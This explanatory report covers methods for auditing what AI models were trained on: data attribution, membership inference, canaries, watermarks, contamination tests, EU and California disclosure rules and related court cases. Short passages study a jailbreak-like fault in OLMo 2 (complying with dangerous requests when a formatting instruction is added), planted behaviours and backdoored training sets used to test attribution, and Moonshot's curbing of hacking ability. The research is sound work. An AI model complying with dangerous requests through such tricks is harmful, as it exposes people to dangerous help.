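To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the unfiltered one 90.5. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

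Few developers publish such comparisons. Filtering raised the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. An auditor could have confirmed that every document on Moonshot's list had been removed, and the model would still have been better at hacking than its predecessor.

The retained programming skills probably account for much of this, since attacking software requires understanding code. The filtering also started late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, with most of the changes in later training. Whatever the base had learned about hacking during pretraining would have remained. An auditor checking such a claim should ask which training stages the removal covered and test the capability directly. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque*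 (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledges the model can still find security flaws.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

An auditor who finds a worrying behaviour in a model will want to know which training data caused it. Researchers call this problem training data attribution. In principle, an auditor could remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the result. A common approach uses gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that an example would make to the model's weights. If that change would make the behaviour more likely, the method counts the example as an influence.

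In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, sometimes complied with dangerous requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They suspected the preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They measured the change in the model's internal activity associated with the behaviour and the change associated with each pair, then ranked the pairs by how similar the two changes were.

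They then retrained the model to check the ranking. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, and keeping them but switching which answer was marked as better reduced it by 78 per cent. The method also outperformed a gradient-based one and an AI judge that read the data, at less than a tenth of the cost. It found pairs that contributed to the behaviour, but more than a third of the behaviour remained after they were removed, so the ranking is not a complete list of the causes.

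In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify which dataset an answer came from. They gave each of five datasets a label and taught the model to add the right label after its answer whenever a secret marker appeared in the prompt. On new questions, two models with 8 billion weights each gave the correct label about 96 per cent of the time.

That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and hazardous science. A small separate classifier that was given the answers did slightly better, at about 98 per cent, and even a simple measure of word overlap reached 94 per cent. The built-in labels had an advantage when answers were single letters, because the other methods had little text to work with. The test also measured whether the model could match a question to the dataset it resembled, not whether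 that dataset caused the answer. In an audit, the developer would assign the labels, so any data it hid would have none.

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model during this kind of training and tested whether gradient methods could find the steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, found the right ones 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour. A developer could present such a result as successful tracing when the method had only picked out the steps that changed the model most. A more specific signal worked in all three runs, so tracing may still be possible.

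Results also depend on choices the auditor makes before starting. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested attribution on training sets with wrong answers, mismatched explanations and backdoors. The best way to specify the behaviour varied with the kind of corrupted data and the method of estimating influence, even when the model and data stayed the same. A company that wanted to clear a particular supplier could try several methods and publish only the result that pointed to another supplier's data, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises explicitly. Auditors could limit this risk by fixing the method in advance and, where the budget allows, retraining the model without the examples identified as responsible, as Xiao and Aranguri did.

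## Inferring training data from a finished model

Attribution methods need all or a large part of the training data. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel usually has only the novel and access to the model. Membership inference is a statistical test for this situation that uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a given text was in its training data.

### How membership inference works

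Training makes a model better at predicting its training text, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been part of that data. To measure this, the auditor feeds in the text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The score is the average of the logarithms,

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_L$ are the tokens of the text $x$. The auditor then scores texts known to be outside the training set and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. If 10 of 1,000 outside texts score above the threshold, the false positive rate is 1 per cent for texts of that kind. The auditor flags any suspect text that scores above it.

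Some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model trained on them. Almost any model will give a high score to a standard software licence and a low score to a poem full of rare words. One correction, called zlib after a compression program, compares the score with how far the program can shrink the text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The most effective correction subtracts the score given by a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text. All three need the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

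Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much trace a single document leaves in a model. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert into the training data. They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. As a reference, they used the version that the Allen Institute for AI had already released, which had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents.

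The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. In 85.4 per cent of pairs, the inserted document's score rose more than its partner's, so training on a document clearly has an effect. But the effect was small, raising the typical probability of each token by about 2 per cent (for example, from 10 to 10.2 per cent), and other differences between documents often obscured it. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false positive rate, the test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. If one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the documents flagged would have been false positives.

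These results used a reference model that no outsider could have for a commercial system. Without a reference model, none of the methods caught more than 1.6 per cent. Some documents were easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but 5.5 per cent of scientific papers.

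Repetition made detection much more likely. In a separate experiment on scientific papers, the test detected 6 per cent of those inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times. The percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels of repetition. A news story that hundreds of websites have copied should be much easier to detect than a page that exists in one place.

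### Why a high score does not prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even a very high score is not sound evidence against a commercial developer. Someone who accuses a developer has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent one. Suppose $D_0$ is the developer's training set with the disputed text $x$ removed, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The false positive rate that matters is then

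$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[S_f(x)>\tau\right],$$

the probability that a model $f$, trained on everything except $x$, would still score $x$ above the threshold. To measure it, the accuser would need to train such models. But the accuser doesn't know what else is in the training set or exactly how the developer trained on it, and could seldom afford the computation anyway.

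Accusers therefore estimate the rate from other texts, often published after the developer finished collecting data. These later texts are certainly outside the training set, but they also differ in other ways. One widely used test set compares Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages about events after the start of 2023. A model from 2022 will predict the later pages less accurately because they mention people and events absent from its training data. The older pages would score higher even if the model had trained on none of them.

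*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers could reliably tell supposed training texts from other texts without using the model at all. A membership test that does well on the same texts may be detecting their dates or style.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on training texts and outside texts matched as closely as possible for quality, date and vocabulary. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random outside one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A classifier given only the texts averaged 0.50, which suggests that the matching worked. The best membership tests reached 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42, a shift that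 could make a test no better than guessing look excellent.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference between them, but the test then covers only a few weeks of material. The texts from before the cutoff may also be missing from the training data. A developer with an official cutoff of April 2023 might have last collected a newspaper's website in 2022. The data would then include none of the paper's articles from March 2023, even though it included thousands of older ones.

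Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still find the published text easier to predict than the same text with the name Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so the drafts don't show how the model would have behaved if only the book had been left out of its training data.

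Training on related documents can make a document easier to predict by more than training on the document itself does. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers left out of the training data also became easier to predict, because the model had trained on similar papers. Their average gain was 0.042 on the logarithmic scale, while training on a paper itself added 0.023. An auditor who compared the excluded papers with, say, news articles could have wrongly accused the developer of training on those papers.

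Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers. In their hypothetical trial, the accused developer collects pictures that closely resemble the ones the auditor flagged but that everyone agrees were not in the training data, then asks the judge to run the auditor's test on them. The false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times as high as on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a kind of picture the model has memorised, but not which exact pictures it trained on, so they are better suited to an early stage of an investigation than to reaching a verdict.

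The objection of Zhang and colleagues applies to outsiders examining a developer that keeps its data and methods secret. If the developer publishes them, an auditor with enough computing power can train the missing model. Banaei and colleagues showed that this model doesn't need to be an exact twin. One trained on the same data in a different random order kept 92 per cent of the twin's advantage over guessing. A developer could also withhold a random half of a collection from training and give the auditor a list of what it withheld, though the auditor would have to trust the list.

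### Canaries, watermarks and extracted passages

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is the canary, a random, unique text placed in data to test later whether it left a trace in a model. A newspaper might generate 1,000 random strings of characters, pick one at random and hide it in the code of its web pages. When a new model comes out, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them.

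Suppose the published string comes first. If the developer never trained on it, the model would be the same whichever string the newspaper had drawn. Exactly one of the 1,000 strings tops that model's ranking (ignoring ties), and the chance that the newspaper happened to draw that one is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the newspaper accuses the developer whenever the published string is among the top $k$ of $N$ candidates, then

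$$\mathrm{FPR}\le \frac{k}{N}.$$

Accepting any of the top ten out of 1,000 would give a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Nobody needs to retrain the model or know what else is in its training data. The strings also have no meaning, so people are unlikely to write about them as they do about Harry Potter.

The calculation works only if the random draw took place before training. A novelist who published a book in 2015 did not pick it at random from 1,000 equally likely novels. She could write 999 alternatives now, but the real one would differ from them in style and fame, so the comparison would have the same problem as one with drafts. A newspaper can put canaries in future articles to detect training on them, but this can't show whether a model was trained on articles it has already published without them.

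An owner should also fix the list and the draw in a way that others can check, for example by publishing a cryptographic commitment to them. Otherwise a dishonest owner could look at the model's ranking first and then claim to have drawn whichever canary came top. Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false accusation. If someone checks one canary against 50 unrelated models, none of which trained on it, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will come first in at least one.

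A successful canary test shows that the string was in the training data, but not how it got there. Another website may have copied the article containing the string, and the developer may have collected that copy.

Watermarked data carries a similar random mark inside ordinary prose. Software uses a secret random number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then generates or rewrites the text so that green words appear more often than expected by chance. Readers don't notice the mark, but a model trained on enough of the text picks up a slight preference for green words. The owner can then count the green words in the model's output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage had 28 green tokens where an unmarked one would have about 9, a result with less than a one in ten trillion probability of occurring by chance.

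According to Zhang and colleagues, the owner can detect the preference when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. That share is realistic for a small fine-tuning set, but 5 per cent of a pretraining set as large as Olmo 3's would be almost 300 billion tokens, far more than any single publisher owns. Like canaries, watermarks have to be in the text before the developer collects it.

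Extraction needs no preparation. The auditor gives the model a short prompt and tries to get it to reproduce a long passage word for word, as plaintiffs in several copyright cases have done. One can view this as a ranking test too. If the auditor tried $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and there were $|\mathcal{U}|$ roughly equally likely ways to continue them, the chance of a false positive is at most about

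$$\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

This chance is high for a model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", because hardly any other continuation is plausible. A coincidental match is practically impossible for three sentences of a newspaper article, because there are so many plausible continuations. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, so the formula justifies a rule of thumb, which is to use short prompts and long, unpredictable passages, but doesn't give a precise error rate. Zhang and colleagues know of no false positives in studies that followed the rule. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes calibrating the test by comparing a candidate passage with similar passages that the model did not train on, which again requires the auditor to have suitable comparison texts.

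Extraction is probably the most persuasive of the three to a judge, since anyone can compare the model's output with the original passage. But it finds only text that the model has memorised almost word for word, and models mostly memorise text that occurs many times in their data. A famous passage may also have come from quotations of the book rather than the book itself.

### Testing a whole collection

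A publisher usually wants to know whether a developer used its archive rather than one particular article. Dataset inference suits this question because it tests a whole collection. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, the presence of an individual text in the training data is nearly undetectable, but pooling weak signals across a dataset is a much easier statistical problem.

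The results of Banaei and colleagues show how much easier it is. Training on a document raised its score relative to its partner's by 0.0221 on average, but the difference varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For one pair, the variation is larger than the effect. Averaged over 13 pairs, its standard deviation falls to

$$\frac{0.0309}{\sqrt{13}}\approx 0.0086,$$

and the effect is then about 2.6 times as large as the noise. Thirteen pairs are therefore enough to detect training on the collection 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent false positive rate.

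The result depends on the matched partners and the close reference model. An auditor who had only the developer's checkpoint from before the last stage of training would need 87 pairs. A larger collection also doesn't remove a systematic difference between the two groups. If every document in an archive is older than its comparison text, averaging over 10,000 documents gives a precise figure that still includes the effect of the age difference.

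In November 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang, in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), combined tests for single documents and for collections. Their method splits each document into chunks and combines several membership scores for each chunk, using a formula fitted to documents whose status the auditor already knows. It then compares each chunk with chunks from outside the training data. The result is a p-value, $p_j$, which is roughly the share of outside chunks that score at least as high. A document with $J$ chunks gets the score

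$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cot(\pi p_j).$$

The cotangent lets a single chunk with a very small $p_j$ strongly affect the sum. A chunk with $p_j=0.5$ adds nothing, while one with $p_j=0.001$ adds about 318. This is useful because a model may have memorised only one passage of a long paper, and a plain average would hide the effect of that passage.

Finally, the auditor compares the document's score with the scores of $n$ other documents known to be outside the training data. If $b$ of them score at least as high, the document's own p-value is

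$$p=\frac{1+b}{n+1}.$$

A document that ranks above all 99 comparison documents gets $p=0.01$. The reasoning is similar to that of the canary test. If the document was not in the training data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first by chance one time in 100.

This holds only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that an unused document from the suspect collection must be statistically interchangeable with the comparison documents. The owner of a canary ensures this by choosing the canary at random, but here the auditor has to assume it.

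Under that assumption, Niu and colleagues prove limits on three kinds of error. A test of one document at the 5 per cent level wrongly flags an unused document at most 5 per cent of the time, and the same limit applies to the test of a whole collection. When the auditor identifies individual documents as training data, the expected share identified wrongly stays below a chosen level, such as 10 per cent. If the scores are only approximately exchangeable, each limit rises by at most $\delta$, a measure of the departure from exchangeability. An auditor cannot measure $\delta$ directly when the dataset is secret.

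The table shows results for three kinds of data. The last two columns are for collections of 30 to 100 documents in which half had been in the training data.

| Data | Model | Documents caught at 1% false positives | Collections flagged | Training documents correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, used in pretraining | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 15.6% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
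| Synthetic educational text, used ten times in fine-tuning | Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 15.2% | 97% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, used twice in fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

The method can often establish that a model trained on part of a collection, but not which part. That may be enough for a publisher negotiating over a whole archive, but an author usually can't use the method to find out whether a model trained on one particular book.

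In these experiments the researchers knew which documents each model had trained on and could take comparison documents from the same source, which an outsider can seldom do. Niu and colleagues suggest using texts published after a model's release, a practice that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Even a small mismatch between the comparison documents and the training data can matter. When the comparison set for the medical data contained too many long answers, the share of wrongly named records exceeded the 10 per cent limit in collections where few records had been used for training. The error guarantees are mathematically sound, but in a dispute the parties would argue about whether the comparison documents were fair.

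### Contamination tests that need only the model's text

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, so the model may do well from memory. The same tests can detect it, but most need token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that needs only the words a model produces.

The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly. The auditor then repeats the test with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed before the text. If the dataset is new to the model, the extracts tend to help, because they reveal its subject and style. If the model has memorised the document, the extracts add little and can distract it. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one patent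 from the training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong, for a score of 85 per cent. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 9 per cent.

Only about a tenth of predictions change, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues test up to 16 positions in each document, where its wording overlaps with the extracts. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 queries.

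On 11 open models with known training data, the test detected 116 of 129 datasets that the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 others. Six of the nine false alarms involved the same collection of patents, so the test wrongly indicated that six of the 11 models had trained on it. An auditor interested in patents would therefore have been misled far more often than the average false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

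The outside datasets were mostly newer than the training data, so the researchers checked whether the test was only detecting dates. A classifier that never used the models could partly separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the test. The researchers then fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets, so that date and style would not differ systematically between the groups, and the test's AUC fell to 0.86. This suggests that the test does detect training, but that differences between the datasets may account for part of the 0.95.

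The test worked much less well on commercial services. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, so they produced the expected token only about 1 per cent of the time. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, datasets that the researchers expected to find in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues think that capable models already predict ordinary text so well that the extracts change very few answers. If so, the test will become less sensitive as models improve. It also requires the user to write the start of the model's reply, a feature that some companies have withdrawn from newer models. The researchers call the commercial audits exploratory and say that such evidence can't prove on its own that a developer used particular data.

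### Why a negative result does not clear a developer

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a developer did or did not train on a document. The test from the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, which catches 3.8 per cent of documents at a 1 per cent false positive rate, finds nothing. The probability that the document was in the training data is now

$$\frac{0.962}{0.962+0.99}\approx 49\%.$$

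The probability was 50 per cent before the test, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. A negative result for a collection of 13 matched pairs would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 17 per cent. But this requires a close reference model and well-matched comparison texts, which an outsider auditing a commercial model is unlikely to have.

Traces also fade as training continues. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted near the start of the run had lost at least 79 per cent of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as detectable as documents inserted late, because the model was updating its weights in larger steps when it trained on them. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left 89 per cent of the average effect intact. The experiment covered only the last stage of pretraining, so it doesn't show what remains of a document that a model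 trained on once, trillions of tokens earlier.

AI rewriting of web text before training can also defeat membership tests, because most of them rely on exact wording, as Shi and colleagues point out. A model could learn everything in a page from a rewritten version and retain no detectable trace of the original sentences. Canaries have the same weakness. If the published string ranks 400th out of 1,000, the developer may never have collected the page, or its software may have removed the hidden string and kept the article.

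*DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine auditing methods against deliberate attempts to conceal or fake the use of a dataset, and found none of them reliable enough. A developer who did leave out a dataset therefore can't show this by passing such tests, and would need records of the training itself, such as a proof of training data.

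## What laws, published summaries and court cases reveal

An outsider who can't find a reliable trace of a dataset in a model has to rely on documents. Developers publish some of these because a law requires it, and they choose the wording themselves. Courts have forced companies to hand over others, such as internal emails and download records, at the request of their opponents in lawsuits.

### What the EU summary must contain

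The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained it on. The rule has applied to new models, including open ones, since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, and the level of detail required depends on where the data came from.

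| Source of the data | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | Who the rights holders are |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | Names of the rest |
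| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and all individual works |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services | How much it used |
| Other AI models | Which models wrote the data | How much they wrote |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public training data in the same medium. A developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text therefore need not name any public text dataset below 150 billion tokens. A public collection of 200,000 books, at 130,000 tokens each, would total 26 billion tokens and could go unnamed.

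The form gives three options for the total amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the middle band, as would a dataset a thousandth of that size. An auditor checking completeness by comparing the amount of text with the developer's chip use would learn almost nothing from such a wide range. The form also has no field for a cryptographic fingerprint, so the summary can't help show whether anyone changed the data later.

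The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the notice says the office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. An author who wants to know whether a novel was used must therefore ask the developer. The notice recommends that developers tell rights holders whether they used content from domains missing from the list, but answering is voluntary.

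The Commission defends the lack of detail by citing the law, which protects trade secrets and calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technical. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the AI Office accepted broad ranges instead of the exact figures the think tank had proposed for the size and composition of the data. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) makes a similar complaint on behalf of people who need the information to enforce their copyright.

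### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which Mozilla supported, presents a method for grading the summaries. The method divides the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave a contact address, and gives more weight to the important ones. It produces one score for transparency, which measures how clear and complete the information is, and another for usefulness, which measures whether a reader could find it, understand it and act on it.

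A search in January 2026 found five documents to grade. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. The summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2 also passed.

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 failed, scoring 33 and 25 per cent. Some sections were missing, and in answer to a question about data sources, Microsoft said only that it follows the laws on personal information. The document had a different title from the official one, so Microsoft may not have intended it as the legal summary.

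These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. The researchers could not inspect the private data, so they could not check whether the answers were true. A developer can also score highly because few questions apply to it, since the scoring ignores the rest. Bria AI, for example, reported using only licensed data, for which the form requires very little.

The researchers found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and the leading developers still had none in March. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that these companies were taking advantage of the year between the obligation taking effect and enforcement starting. Some had put a few sentences about training data in their general documentation, but these did not meet even the weakened standard, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

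### Who has published since enforcement began

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and all six of those companies have now published summaries for at least some models. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, tracks which models have summaries. It published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, and 46 models that the group thinks need one but don't have it. The table shows the group's grades for a selection of models, on a scale from A+ to F.

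| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
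| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades were low because developers left out specific details. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires the top 10 per cent. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version. Each version is a separate, dated crawl, so knowing the date would let an author or researcher search the pages the developer started from.

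Some summaries make it hard to tell what a developer did. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which would be true even if it had used none of them on the model in question. Google covered broad families of models with a single document, even though it had trained those models differently. The summaries also left out the disputed sources. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary gave no information about which domains it had scraped.

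The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the form or had not answered informal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that they must also provide detailed summaries of their training data. A separate set of requests concerned safety and security.

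Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes that the Commission has not named the companies. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, and points out that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

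The requests may already have had some effect. In August the Dublin group could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the group's tracker now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help identify datasets that the summaries omit, because employees may know about them.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to the public since January 2022, including substantially modified versions of existing systems. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 categories of information that developers must post, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and any cleaning of the data.

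Several of these are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the data includes anything under copyright. The answer is almost certainly yes for any model trained on web pages, so it doesn't help a particular author. The law also requires only a "high-level summary", a term it doesn't define.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) uses OpenAI's posting as its main example. The posting lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit almost any large commercial model. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included, and it doesn't state whether the company collected private information.

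xAI has challenged the law in court. The company argues that it would have to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and that the state can't compel it to speak. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Orr thinks even a more detailed list would miss much of what matters, because it would not explain why a developer chose the data. For example, a company can state that it crawled the web without explaining how its crawler decides which pages to visit. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the developer's reasons, though an auditor checking contents or provenance may not.

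### Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, with one point for each of 100 questions. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though Stanford had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

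OpenAI scored 1 out of 20 on the questions about data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It earned the point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It had disclosed nothing on 15 questions, including those about the dataset's size and languages. Its answers to the other four were too vague to count. For instance, OpenAI said that its data processing included "rigorous filtering", but a full answer would have listed each step.

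One of the 15 covers whether anyone financially independent of the company has direct access to the data, which an outside audit of its contents would require. OpenAI named nobody, though an outsider may have had access that the company did not disclose.

The index gives points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. A company can earn the point about the pay and conditions of its data workers by admitting that it doesn't know them. The index doesn't test companies' claims, so a high score means that an auditor has more of them to test.

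### When a publisher can't show that its articles were used

Secrecy about training data can prevent a court from deciding a copyright claim. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the court in Budapest referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to that court, considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

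He did accept the questions about articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering a user, since Gemini had presumably used Like Company's articles this way. A publisher can see this use in the chatbot's answers, which makes it easier to show than use in training. The EU summary, however, gives little detail about training material and doesn't have to cover retrieved material unless the model learns from it.

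In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, has produced much more specific evidence about training data than any published summary.

### Anthropic's pirated books

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. In an order of June 2025, Judge William Alsup drew on the company's internal records and its employees' testimony to describe in detail where the books came from. Anthropic agreed later that year to settle for $1.5 billion.

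In early 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least 5 million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis. In 2022 it downloaded at least 2 million more from Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

The legal outcome depended on this history, which no test of the finished model could have revealed. Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use, but he did not excuse its library of pirated copies.

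His order also records that Anthropic kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them any more. An EU summary covers only the content used in training, so even a complete one could leave out files that a company had collected but never used.

The settlement, worth roughly $3,100 a book, produced a list of about 482,000 books, which authors can search to see whether they are owed money. The list covers only books that came from the two pirate sites and met certain conditions, such as registration with the US Copyright Office, so a book missing from it may still have been in Anthropic's files. A book's presence on the list also doesn't show that any particular version of Claude was trained on it.

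Some records stayed sealed until after the settlement. In January 2026 the court released internal papers in which Anthropic called its scanning programme Project Panama and said it didn't want people to know about the programme. Because the case never reached trial, no jury weighed the evidence. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files unless it has a legal duty to keep them, so a later auditor may have to rely on the court record.

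### Searching OpenAI's training data

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and obtained permission to search the training data directly. OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers on its own servers) where the newspaper's lawyers and experts could look for *Times* articles.

The arrangement left OpenAI in control of the evidence. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the newspaper team's programs and search results from one of the machines. The lawyers and their experts had by then spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspaper could not use the recovered material to show where its articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change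 to the machine's settings that the newspaper had requested.

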